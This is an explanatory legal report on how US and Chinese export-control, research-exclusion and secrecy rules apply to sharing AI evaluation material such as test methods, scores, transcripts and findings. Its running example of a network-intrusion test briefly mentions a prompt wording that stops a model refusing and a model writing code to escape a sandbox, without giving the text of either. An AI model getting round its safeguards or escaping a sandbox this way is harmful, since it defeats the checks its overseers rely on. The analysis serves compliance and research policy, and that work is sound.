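# Export Controls, Research Exclusions and State Secrets in the Sharing of AI Evaluation Knowledge between the United States and China

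## What evaluation knowledge consists of and which laws can reach it

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system to find out what it can do and how it fails. AI developers, universities and government institutes run such tests. Evaluation knowledge is what they learn and build in the process, and much of it would be useful to people who test similar systems in another country. Two bodies of law restrict its movement between the United States and China. Export controls limit the goods and information that people may send or show to foreigners. Secrecy laws limit what people may disclose to anyone not authorized to receive it.

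### Six kinds of evaluation knowledge

Suppose a laboratory runs an ordinary test of whether a model can break into a company's computer network. By the end, the laboratory holds six kinds of thing, and each may have a different legal status.

| Kind | Example from the network test |
|---|---|
| Written method | A protocol that gives the model twenty attempts at each network, without human help, and counts an attempt as a success if the model retrieves a planted file |
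| Test questions or tasks | Forty simulated networks, each with its own weaknesses and its own planted file |
| Software that runs the test | The program that starts each simulated network, passes the model's commands to it and records the outcome |
| Aggregate score | "The model got into 31 of the 40 networks" |
| Full transcripts | Every command the model typed and every reply it received, over 800 attempts |
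| Specific finding | A form of words that stops the model refusing (a safeguard failure), or a flaw in real router software that the model came across and the manufacturer has not yet patched |

The score indicates how worried a reader should be but reveals almost nothing about how to break into a network. The transcripts may record a break-in step by step. The method and the tasks fall somewhere in between, and how much they reveal depends on their detail. A one-page protocol, for example, reveals less than forty working targets with their solutions.

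In practice, a single document often contains several kinds of evaluation knowledge. A paper about a method usually includes a few sample tasks, and transcripts contain the tasks almost by definition. A transcript that nobody has read closely may also contain a specific finding, so a laboratory that shares all 800 attempts may disclose an unpatched flaw without knowing it.

A dangerous-capability finding is a result showing that a model can materially help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Such findings can fall under more than one category in the table, and a single number can be enough. If the 40 networks resemble real ones, "31 of 40" is a dangerous-capability finding, even though it contains no instructions for an attack.

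### When a conversation is an export

The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover civilian goods, software and technology, as well as "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications.

"Technology" has a narrower meaning in these rules than in ordinary speech. BIS's *Part 772*, which contains the definitions, defines it as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for a few related activities such as installation and repair. The information can take any form, including speech, tables, diagrams, manuals and whatever a person can learn by looking. Whether it is "necessary" matters more than its form, because a note in BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, puts information that does not meet the definition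 outside the EAR. An aggregate score such as "31 of 40" probably fails the definition, since it is hard to name an item that anyone could develop or use with that figure alone. It is much harder to argue that transcripts showing how to build a working attack tool fall outside the definition.

An export, in the same chapter, is any transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. It is also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which BIS calls a deemed export. A release can happen through an oral or written exchange, or through an inspection that reveals the technology. Several things that researchers do every week therefore qualify:

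- Talking. An engineer in Boston explains unpublished test software to a colleague in Beijing over the telephone.
- Emailing. Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory that the University of California manages, lists emailed technical data among its examples of exports for staff.
- Uploading. The same guidance counts letting a foreign party download technical data. Much depends on who else can download it. If the file is open to everyone without restriction, posting it is publication, which generally takes it outside the EAR. If only an invited partner in Shanghai has access, the upload is a private transfer.
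- Showing a screen. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways in which a deemed export can occur.

If sending the files would need permission, BIS requires comparable permission to share a password knowing that it will release them. This applies even if the files stay on a server in Virginia and the sender shares only the login.

These acts are regulated only when the material is subject to the EAR, meaning that the regulations cover it. Even then, they may be lawful without a licence, which is the government's permission for an export that would otherwise be unlawful, and BIS warns readers not to confuse being subject to the EAR with needing a licence. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, many university projects never need one.

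Whether a project needs an export licence depends partly on the Commerce Control List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of items that call for particular care. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list are designated EAR99. These items often don't need a licence, though the recipient or the intended use can make one necessary.

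Military items fall under the separate and stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. The ITAR control items on the US Munitions List and related information, called "technical data". Export again includes both sending an item abroad and releasing technical data to a foreign person in the United States, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 120.50*. Nearly every export of a listed item needs a licence, according to Berkeley Lab, and the State Department's general policy is to refuse licences for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The ITAR also cover services, including helping a foreign person to test a defence article. They could therefore apply to an evaluation of a model built into a weapon's targeting system, but are unlikely to apply to an evaluation of a general-purpose chatbot.

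China has rough counterparts for most of these terms. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers dual-use, military and nuclear items, including related technical materials and other data (Article 2, bilingual text from China Justice Observer, 2020). The law applies to transfers out of the country and also when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreign one, so a conversation in a Beijing office can be covered, just as one in Boston can. China's dual-use regulation also covers transfers from the mainland to Hong Kong, according to a translator's note by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Ministry of Commerce has roughly the same role as BIS. Together with the science ministry, it issues a separate list under China's foreign trade legislation, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Technologies listed as restricted need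 an export licence.

### The questions a US sender asks

BIS's *Part 732* sets out a long series of numbered steps for exporters of anything from machine tools to software. Someone in the United States who wants to send evaluation knowledge to China can use a shorter list of four questions.

1. Does an exclusion apply? The sender first checks that the item does not belong exclusively to another agency, such as the State Department under the ITAR. After that the question is whether the material is already public, or comes from research whose authors are free to publish it. If so, it is outside the EAR. One restriction survives: US persons may not support weapons proliferation, even with public information.
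2. Which entry on the control list fits the material? Senders may classify it themselves, and they answer for their mistakes. For most listed items, the reasons for control attached to the ECCN, read against a chart of countries, show whether an export to China needs a licence.
3. Who will receive it, and for what purpose? EAR99 material has to pass this question too. A university that BIS has placed on its Entity List of foreign parties may need a licence for something that the university across the road can have freely.
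4. Does secrecy law apply? This is not one of BIS's steps, and Part 732 leaves every other federal authority untouched. The exclusion for published material covers only unclassified information in any case.

The first question matters most, because material that passes it needs no classification and no licence under the EAR. A careful sender still considers the fourth, because the holder of a finding that lies wholly outside the export rules may have no right to disclose it.

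With limited exceptions, all items in the United States are subject to the EAR, wherever they came from. If a Shanghai laboratory sends its unpublished test software to Boston, the copy in Boston is subject to the EAR, and sending it back is an export. The export may well need no licence, but somebody has to check.

### The questions a Chinese sender asks

A sender in China first checks the export catalogue. The translator's note to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, an English version of the December 2023 text, describes two parts: technologies that nobody may export under any circumstances, and a much longer list of restricted ones. The note describes the catalogue and two dual-use lists as three major control documents, so a careful sender also checks those lists. Since 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) has also required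 exporters to register certain transfers of 23 AI technologies it has proposed adding to the catalogue, while the draft is pending.

Under Chinese secrecy law, a state secret is classified information that affects national security and interests. A work secret is unclassified official information whose leak would cause harm. This second category matters to anyone who evaluates models for a Chinese public body.

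The last question is whether the material contains protected data. The Data Security Law protects two classes, important data and core data, with stricter rules for core data. Transcripts and test sets are the obvious candidates because either may contain records from real systems. Separate rules on software vulnerabilities are relevant to a finding such as the router flaw.

A favourable answer to the first question leaves more legal questions open in China than in the United States, because absence from the catalogue does not show whether secrecy or data rules apply. The sender therefore has to answer all three questions, whatever the answer to the first.

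Whether a transfer is legal in one country also does not settle whether it is legal in the other. BIS states that complying with either the EAR or foreign law does not excuse breaking the other. Every item transferred in a joint project must therefore be allowed under both countries' laws.

### Two starting points

The order of the questions suggests that US export law starts from written exclusions for open science, which researchers can apply to their own work before they speak to any official. Chinese law combines a list of technologies with secrecy categories that officials can extend. If so, American researchers who plan to publish have a fairly predictable way to share their work, while a Chinese researcher with the same paper depends more on how an authority judges it.

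China's draft also has a written exclusion, for AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar routes. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that the spokesperson for the commerce ministry (商务部) presented this as support for international exchange. The exclusion looks narrower than the American one, because it covers technology that is already public, whereas BIS also excludes the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish but have not yet published. This difference matters greatly to two teams in the middle of a joint evaluation, because they exchange drafts and raw results that are not yet public.

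American officials have discretion too. BIS can send a single company an "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular export, without changing the published list. The Chinese ministry reserved a similar power in the October announcement to require registration in further cases by notice. The contrast holds only if the US exclusions still apply when BIS issues such a letter, and if Chinese secrecy law can in fact restrict material that the catalogue leaves free.

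## Testing whether material counts as published or as fundamental research

For most evaluation knowledge, two short sections of Part 734 determine whether an exclusion applies. Section 734.7 covers published material, and section 734.8 covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. BIS rewrote both in June 2016, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, partly to bring their terms closer to those of the ITAR. By August 2026, it had amended section 734.7 three more times but had not amended section 734.8 again.

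Material needs to pass only one of the two tests. A hobbyist's blog post can be published without being research, and an unfinished dataset can come from fundamental research before anyone outside the team has seen it.

### What counts as published

Section 734.7 covers unclassified technology or software made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists five ways of doing this in *§ 734.7 Published*. The list is introduced with "such as", so other ways can count too.

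1. Subscriptions open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the information.
2. Libraries and other collections that the public can enter and use.
3. Unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend.
4. Unlimited distribution in any other form, including a post on a website that is open to the public.
5. Submission of unpublished work to certain readers, with the intention of making it public if they accept it.

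An open code repository fits the fourth description. A repository that releases test tasks only to applicants whom the laboratory approves probably doesn't. Terms that forbid users to pass the files on also count against treating them as published. Under the current text, material can count as published even if people have to pay for it, though price once mattered more. Under an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which BIS has since removed, databases were free of the controls if they were sold at no more than the cost of production and distribution, or if a public library held them.

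For joint projects, the provision on submissions matters most because it applies before publication. It allows manuscripts, presentations, computer-readable datasets, formulas, imagery and algorithms to be submitted to domestic or foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, researchers conducting fundamental research, or organisers of open conferences. An author in Boston can therefore email a draft and its dataset to a co-author in Shanghai without a licence if they intend to publish both. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research that its authors intend to publish counts as fundamental whether or not a journal accepts it.

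The intention to publish has to cover the material sent, though. If the authors plan to publish a summary but keep the 800 transcripts of their network test private, emailing the transcripts is not a submission in this sense.

Two kinds of material stay under the EAR even after publication. The first is certain encryption software, except publicly available object code whose source code meets further conditions. The second is files that a machine can use directly to make gun parts. BIS has written no similar exception for dangerous AI findings. Posting a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards therefore counts as publishing it, and the EAR no longer cover that text, even if posting it was unwise.

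### What counts as fundamental research

Section 734.8(c) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The definition isn't limited to universities. According to an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), an author's place of work likewise made no difference, but publication restrictions from an employer or other sponsor did.

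Under paragraph (a), the technology or software must arise during such research or result from it, and the researchers must intend to publish it. Under paragraph (b), BIS treats material as intended for publication "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" it without restriction. A university group therefore doesn't need a publication plan for every log file.

Many institutions read papers before they go out, and BIS accepts three kinds of review:

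- A review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily.
- A sponsor's review solely to make sure that the paper doesn't accidentally disclose proprietary information that the sponsor supplied.
- For scientists and engineers at a federal agency or a federally funded research and development centre, any appropriate system that the agency or centre has devised to control what they release.

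A developer that gives a university access to an unreleased model may check that the paper doesn't reveal the model's architecture. If the developer can also remove an embarrassing result, its review is no longer "solely" for that purpose, as the exclusion requires, and the material may no longer qualify.

Research that a team voluntarily submits to the US government before publication still qualifies as fundamental research when the team releases it in line with the review and any resulting controls. Government-funded work under specific national security controls qualifies only when the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. BIS's examples of such controls include a government right to refuse publication, limits on showing unpublished results to non-citizens, and limits on who may take part. A general clause reminding researchers of export laws does not count as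 a specific control.

Technology that is already subject to the EAR stays subject to it when released to a team for use in fundamental research. For example, if a company lends a university team its unpublished test software, the team can send its own results to Shanghai under section 734.8, but that section does not cover the borrowed software.

### Directive 189 and the ITAR version

The policy behind the exclusion comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued on 21 September 1985. According to a majority staff report from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), Eastern Bloc countries were acquiring American technology to strengthen their militaries, but a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that fundamental research contributed only slightly to the transfer of technology to the Soviet Union. The administration decided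 to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify federally funded research where national security required control.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the directive as still current. A 2010 Defense Department memorandum gave the military departments guidance to the same effect, according to UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies. The directive allows other restrictions that a statute provides for. Its rule on classification covers only federally funded research, whereas section 734.8 applies regardless of who funds the research.

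The ITAR have a similar rule in their definition of the public domain, section 120.34. As Oklahoma State University quotes it, the section defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. University research loses that status if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the US government funds the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply. Because this wording is about university research, a company that tests a model inside a weapon's targeting system has a weaker claim to that status than under the EAR.

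### When a team publishes its method and withholds its findings

Suppose a university team runs the network test and posts its protocol and aggregate score, but withholds the transcripts and a prompt wording that stops the model from refusing, both of which would help attackers. Does the exclusion cover the whole project, or must each item qualify separately?

The text mostly supports the item-by-item reading. Paragraph (a) excludes "technology" and "software" from the EAR and doesn't mention projects. The phrase "to the extent that" in paragraph (b) makes little sense unless some results can qualify while others don't. The most direct support is a note to paragraph (a), which says that once a researcher, institution or company decides to restrict part of its results, that part becomes subject to the EAR if it otherwise falls within their scope. The note makes no exception for good motives,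 so withholding a result to protect the public has the same effect as withholding it to make money.

On this reading, the method is outside the EAR because the team has published it. The score is also outside the EAR, and probably was never "technology". The transcripts and the form of words are subject to the EAR to the extent that they are technology or software. For those, the sender must next check the classification and the recipient.

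Paragraph (c) could also be read more strictly. It defines fundamental research partly by the absence of accepted restrictions, so a team that has accepted a restriction on *any* of its results might not be doing fundamental research at all. Its harmless drafts would then be subject to the EAR along with the dangerous transcripts. This reading seems weaker, given the words "to the extent that", especially where the team chose secrecy itself rather than accepting a restriction from someone else. It is stronger where a sponsor demanded the secrecy. A cautious team can avoid the problem by publishing the method before it sends anything, because section 734.7 then covers the method however section 734.8 is read.

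Whether the transcripts are subject to the EAR also depends on when the team decides to withhold them. Until then, the team is free to publish them and can probably share them with a colleague in Shanghai as they are produced. Afterwards, the same files are subject to the EAR. BIS doesn't define what counts as a decision, but a written policy never to release working attack transcripts looks like one made in advance. If so, a laboratory with a careful release policy has less freedom to share its raw results than one with no policy.

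If the team finds the unpatched flaw in real router software and promises the manufacturer to keep quiet until there is a patch, it has accepted a temporary restriction on publication. The finding can qualify as fundamental research again once the restriction has expired. The case is harder to classify if the team promises nothing but decides to hold the finding back for now, because it still intends to publish and is free to do so.

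Asking BIS may not help much. Only BIS decides whether an item is subject to the EAR, and it offers advisory opinions on licensing, but section 734.3(d) bars people from relying on an advisory opinion or a classification as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR". A team with a hard case mostly has to rely on its own reading, and would do well to record what it decided and when.

### Held-out questions, confidential results and private sharing

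Evaluators keep some test questions private because developers can train a model on questions they have seen, and a high score then means little. The evaluators don't intend to publish these questions, at least while the test is in use, so section 734.8 doesn't protect them. Section 734.7 doesn't protect them either. Its provision for sending work to other researchers also requires an intention to make the work public.

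How much this matters depends on the questions. The EAR don't cover a multiple-choice question about medieval history anyway, because it isn't technology, but they do cover forty simulated networks with planted weaknesses, which are software. A firm plan to retire the set and publish it in two years would help the sender's case, since section 734.8 sets no deadline for publication. But the team is treating the questions as restricted in the meantime, so it is safer to assume that they stay subject to the EAR until the team releases them.

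Whether an export occurs at all can depend on how the test is set up. An American evaluator who sends private questions to a model hosted in China is sending them out of the United States. If the Chinese developer has released the model's weights, the evaluator can instead run the model on a server in the United States and send only the score to China.

If academics test an unreleased model for its developer under a non-disclosure agreement that covers all their results, they have accepted a restriction for proprietary reasons. The results therefore fall outside section 734.8, even if the academics publish all their other work. An agreement that lets the developer remove only its own confidential information is different, because BIS permits that kind of sponsor review. If the developer later lifts the restriction on some of the results, those results can qualify as fundamental research.

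The remaining case is a method that one laboratory sends privately to a single rival, with no plan to publish. The method isn't published, because only one company receives it. It doesn't qualify as fundamental research under section 734.8, because the sender has chosen to keep it restricted. If it is detailed enough to count as technology, it is subject to the EAR.

The laboratory could post the same method on the internet, where the rival could read it, and no EAR question would remain. If it shares the method only with the rival, it has to check the method's classification and who the recipient is. For a method that would help attackers, private sharing is surely more responsible than publication, but the rules make it harder.

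### How a contract or a promise ends the exclusion

Berkeley Lab gives its staff a short version of the test. The work must be fundamental research, the researchers must intend to publish, and they must have accepted no restrictions on publication or access. A project fails if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if the researchers have agreed to restrict who may join the team by citizenship.

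The point about citizenship is broader than the corresponding example in the EAR, which concerns controls the government imposes on research it funds. A private sponsor's demand to keep Chinese nationals off a project doesn't fit that example. But if the researchers accept the demand for national security or proprietary reasons, it could still end the exclusion under the general definition, so it is sensible to follow the laboratory's stricter rule.

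Restrictions in side agreements are easier to miss than those in the official contract. The definition in section 734.8 depends on what the researchers have accepted, which can be more than the university's contracts office has signed. If a professor promises a company by email to hold back results until it agrees to their release, the project can lose its exclusion, at least for those results, even if the official contract contains no such restriction. The same could happen when a doctoral student signs a confidentiality agreement to get early access to a model. Terms of use that forbid publishing test results might also count as a restriction, though the regulation is unclear on this.

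### Universities, companies and government institutes

A university group is in the best position because it ordinarily publishes its work. Its main risk comes from the promises it makes to sponsors and to companies that lend it models.

A company laboratory can also use section 734.8, but its researchers usually can't publish without permission. A review that checks a paper only for patent rights is harmless, but if managers can refuse publication for any reason, the researchers aren't free to publish until the managers approve. A company scientist can therefore send an approved paper to a colleague in Shanghai but takes a risk with a draft still awaiting approval. The co-author provision in section 734.7 may offer a second ground, because it doesn't mention freedom to publish. It does depend on an intention to publish, so a company that hasn't decided whether to publish can hardly rely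 on it.

Scientists at a federal agency get the most generous treatment. BIS treats their research as intended for publication even if the agency has a strict clearance system, whereas an equivalent system at a company could end the exclusion. If the agency decides to keep a finding restricted, however, the note on withheld results applies to it as to any other institution. The treatment also covers only people who work for the agency or the research centre, so a company that tests its model with a government institute doesn't qualify. The company has to rely on the provision for voluntary government review, and its testing agreement may contain its own secrecy terms.

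### The dispute over narrowing the exclusion for China

Republicans in the House of Representatives have led the campaign to narrow the exclusion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee staff report called the exclusion something close to a loophole. Its main example was a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant that, according to a May 2022 account, indirectly funded research involving a Chinese party on the Entity List. The American recipient had told the foundation that the grant was legal because the work was fundamental research, "so the Entity List doesn't apply here". The report recommended reforming Directive 189 and cited Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, who argued that the possibility of future publication shouldn't exempt research from controls today.

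That objection is fair, because section 734.8 frees material long before the public can see it. The staff's argument that the concept first focused on basic research and later expanded to applied work is weaker, because the 1985 definition, as Mayer Brown quotes it, already covered "basic and applied research in science and engineering".

Most of the numbers come from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), its majority staff report with the House education committee, found 8,829 papers over about ten years that acknowledged Defense Department funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions. Of these, 695 concerned AI and autonomy, and more than 2,000 had co-authors with direct ties to China's defence research and industrial base. The annual number peaked in 2018. The committee's follow-up report, *Fox in the Henhouse*, found about 1,400 such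 papers from June 2023 to June 2025, just over half of which involved defence-linked institutions.

COGR, an association of research universities, has criticized this method. In reviewing a later report that also relied on co-authorship, it relayed concerns that a joint paper doesn't establish how deep a collaboration was, or even that a meaningful one took place. Publication is also slow, so the institution listed under an author's name may not be where that person worked during the research. These objections weaken the totals more than they weaken individual cases, such as the 12-year partnership in *Fox in the Henhouse* for which the committee obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to those documents, the partnership led China to new materials and technologies for advanced weapons.

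The committee's better argument, made in its 2024 report, is that researchers acquire practical skill that never appears in the paper, even if their team eventually publishes its results. In AI testing, for example, a paper may report that a model broke into 31 networks, while a colleague who sat in on the work also learned which prompts failed and why. Section 734.8 does little to stop that transfer, since it exempts what arises *during* research as long as the researchers are free to publish it. In the same report, the committee accepted that openness was the right policy for most fields and limited its complaint to dual-use, critical and emerging technologies.

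Congress has had several proposals before it:

- In December 2023 the Select Committee adopted a bipartisan report that would ban US research with Chinese entities involved in military research, as Taylor (2023), in *CCP Committee Proposes Research Security and Tech Development Initiatives*, reported. A response from the computing researchers' association CRA (2024) quotes another of its recommendations, which would require institutions to get export licences for some uses of controlled items with a clear national security connection.
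- The 2024 report's recommendations would also block sensitive research ties with firms such as Huawei and Hikvision, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panels Call for More Guardrails on Research With China* (2024).
- The Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, announced the SAFE Research Act with the 2025 report. It would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions that a foreign adversary controls and that pose a national security risk.
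- The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would bar federal funds for fundamental research with a broad class of Chinese institutions. Mayer Brown still listed it as draft legislation in March 2026.

Mayer Brown also describes an amendment to the annual defence bill that Congress did not enact. It would have required universities to track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work with designated foreign entities.

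Most of these proposals would leave section 734.8 unchanged and restrict who gets federal money, and the executive branch has taken similar steps. After the 2025 report, the Pentagon barred fundamental-research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the NSF replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted entities and their employees. The Pentagon has also added prominent Chinese universities to its research security list, and in October Moolenaar asked it to add 58 more schools and 62 laboratories, according to AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on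 more Chinese schools* (2026).

These conditions don't bind a company laboratory that takes no federal money. For a funded university team, they may affect the export exclusion as well as the grant. BIS's examples of national security controls include limits on which categories of people may take part in a project, and a condition that bars employees of certain Chinese institutions resembles such a limit. The project's results qualify for the exclusion under section 734.8 only if the team has complied with the control. A team that quietly includes a colleague from a banned university could therefore break its grant terms and lose the exclusion.

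The White House budget office has proposed a wider rule that would limit foreign collaboration in federally funded research across the government. It is modeled on the Wolf Amendment, which bars scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China. The rule was due to take effect on 1 October 2026, but the state-run newspaper China Daily reported that the Senate had passed a stopgap spending measure that blocks it until 11 December. In late November the block still depended on that measure, according to *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics.

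Science and university groups have warned that the rule could effectively end federal funding for work with China's leading universities. Critics quoted in China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) spoke of a "near-complete decoupling" of the two scientific communities. China Daily has an obvious interest in that message, but American universities have themselves defended the fundamental-research exclusion. In its *Comment Letter* to BIS, the association COGR accepted the need to protect sensitive technologies and strongly supported keeping the exclusion. It also objected to a special licensing policy for sharing quantum technology with foreign researchers in the United States, because the policy could unnecessarily complicate compliance for research institutions.

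## Classifying what stays under United States export rules

A laboratory that keeps its transcripts or test networks private can't use the exclusions for open science, so it has to classify the material before sending it to China. It first checks whether the material is an "item", which under the EAR means a commodity, software or technology. If so, it looks for an entry on the Commerce Control List that describes the material. If there is no such entry, the material is EAR99.

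### Is a test "technology"?

The forty simulated networks and the program that runs them are easy to classify. They are software, which BIS defines as one or more programs fixed in any tangible medium. Unlike software, technology counts as an item only if it is necessary for something else, so the argument is about whether the written method, the score, the transcripts and the findings meet that test.

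The argument that evaluations are not "technology" rests on the word "necessary" in that term's definition. A test measures a model that already exists. A developer in Shanghai can build and run a similar model without knowing how a laboratory in Boston tests its own, and can design a different test if it wants one. On this view, an evaluation is like a car review, which may interest rival manufacturers but is not something they need to build a car.

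The case in favour starts with the definitions. BIS defines "development" as every stage before serial production, including design analyses and prototype testing. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, staff guidance from a US national laboratory at Stanford, counts inspection, testing and quality assurance as production technology. BIS also treats a modified design as a new item, and the information used to modify it as technology for developing or producing that item.

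A detailed evaluation can come close to instructions for making such a modification. In the network test, the model failed on nine of the forty networks, and the transcripts show where each attempt went wrong, so a rival would know what to train next. Another model can learn by imitating the successful attempts. Because a program can mark the results, a developer could also use the forty networks as training exercises.

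One entry on the control list supports the view that test results can be technology, at least in information security. ECCN 5E002 covers technology for encryption and other information security products. Under a note to the entry, as BIS printed it in January 2025, this technology includes technical data that results from evaluating how a product implements the listed security functions. The note also supports the opposing view, since BIS would have had little need to write it if test results always counted as technology.

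Whether the material counts as technology probably depends on how much detail it contains. A one-page protocol, like a bare score, probably doesn't. A full set of transcripts with an analysis of every failure is hard to distinguish from the "design analyses" that BIS expressly includes, so a careful sender would treat it as technology. Doing so often adds little burden, because technology for an unlisted item is normally EAR99.

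### Matching technology to an entry

BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774* contains the General Technology Note, which controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. "Required" is narrower than "necessary" because it covers only the portion of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for achieving the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions.

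BIS gives the example of a product that is on the list only if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Technologies A, B and C allow a manufacturer to reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E allows it to reach 400 or above. Only D and E are "required" for the controlled product, although the manufacturer can't make it without the other three. By the same reasoning, general advice on testing software isn't controlled merely because somebody could also apply it to a listed hacking tool.

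"Use" is also narrower than it sounds. The definition lists operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS has long read it as requiring all six unless an entry lists fewer. Instructions for running a listed program may therefore fall outside an entry that controls technology for its "use".

Technology required for a controlled product stays controlled even when the recipient wants it for a less sensitive product, so the recipient's plans, however well explained, don't change the classification.

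The sender therefore has to identify the item the technology is for. In most evaluations that item is the AI model, and for 22 months the control list had an entry for certain models.

### The rise and removal of ECCN 4E091

ECCN 4E091 came from BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025. It covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its outputs. BIS reasoned that foreign actors might obtain or reconstruct the rest of an advanced model but couldn't use it without the weights, and couldn't train their own without thousands of advanced chips. It also noted that having the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

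The entry applied to models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, counting later training such as fine-tuning but not the collection of the data. A technical note showed how to count them for a simple network with N learned parameters. Each example in the training data takes 2N operations to pass forward through the network and 4N to pass back, so training on D examples takes

6 × N × D operations.

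A language model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on roughly 17 trillion words or fragments of words.

The entry didn't control a model's weights if the developer had published them within the meaning of section 734.7. Models derived from these open weights were also exempt, unless the additional training exceeded a set amount. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, and pointed out that open weights let independent researchers assess those risks.

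The rule would also have given evaluation scores a legal function. It exempted closed models that needed less training than matching the best open model would take, with capability measured by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". An exporter could rely on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a classification. The control on closed models could have loosened each time somebody published a stronger open model.

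If the entry still covered a model, exporters needed a licence to send its weights anywhere in the world. BIS would presume denial except for the United States and 18 favoured destinations, so a licence application to send weights to China would almost certainly have failed. The rule placed no new restriction on using a model remotely through an app or API.

None of this took effect in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, until BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the new rule removes ECCN 4E091 and most of the Diffusion Rule. It also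 describes a lack of clarity, before the removal, about parts of the Diffusion Rule that had codified earlier BIS guidance.

The control list now has no entry written for model weights, and apparently none for AI evaluation methods. Unpublished weights are probably classified as EAR99 unless another entry describes what the model does. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter.

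The removal changes less for evaluators than it might seem. The general technology entry for computers, 4E001.a, covers technology for listed equipment and software, which have codes beginning 4A and 4D. Model weights were listed under 4E091, so even as written, 4E001.a did not cover information about how to develop or test them. 4E091 would not have required a laboratory to get a licence before sending a detailed method for testing a controlled model to Shanghai, as long as the weights stayed in the United States.

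### What the November rule added

The same rule introduced a control on remote computing. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the control to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800-unit threshold in BIS's main entry for advanced chips, or fewer faster ones. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, and will review licence applications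 case by case.

The rule controls chips and their associated software and technology, so it doesn't make a transcript or a test method harder to send. It could affect a Chinese developer that rents thousands of chips abroad and uses some of them for very large evaluations. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold also counts computing power across linked data centres. It adds that the public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

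The rule is also relevant to joint testing through remote access. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has historically not treated foreigners' use of software on a US server as an export, provided they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing that position but not wholly overturning it.

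A laboratory in Boston could let a colleague in Shanghai start a test run through a web page, and the software would arguably stay in Boston. But if the page shows a working attack as the model writes it, the colleague may still receive controlled technology.

### Hacking tools and unpatched flaws

Because no entry covers the model or the method, the main risk lies in the test's contents. For cyber evaluations, the central entry is 4E001.c, which controls technology for the development of "intrusion software". BIS defines this as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

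Much of what happens in a network test doesn't meet that definition. If the model guesses a weak password and copies the planted file, it hasn't developed intrusion software. If it writes code that escapes a sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted programs, and then takes the file, it probably has. The transcript of the sandbox escape may contain technology under 4E001.c, while the transcript of the password guess is EAR99. The laboratory can't distinguish them by score, so somebody has to search the transcripts of successful attempts before sending them.

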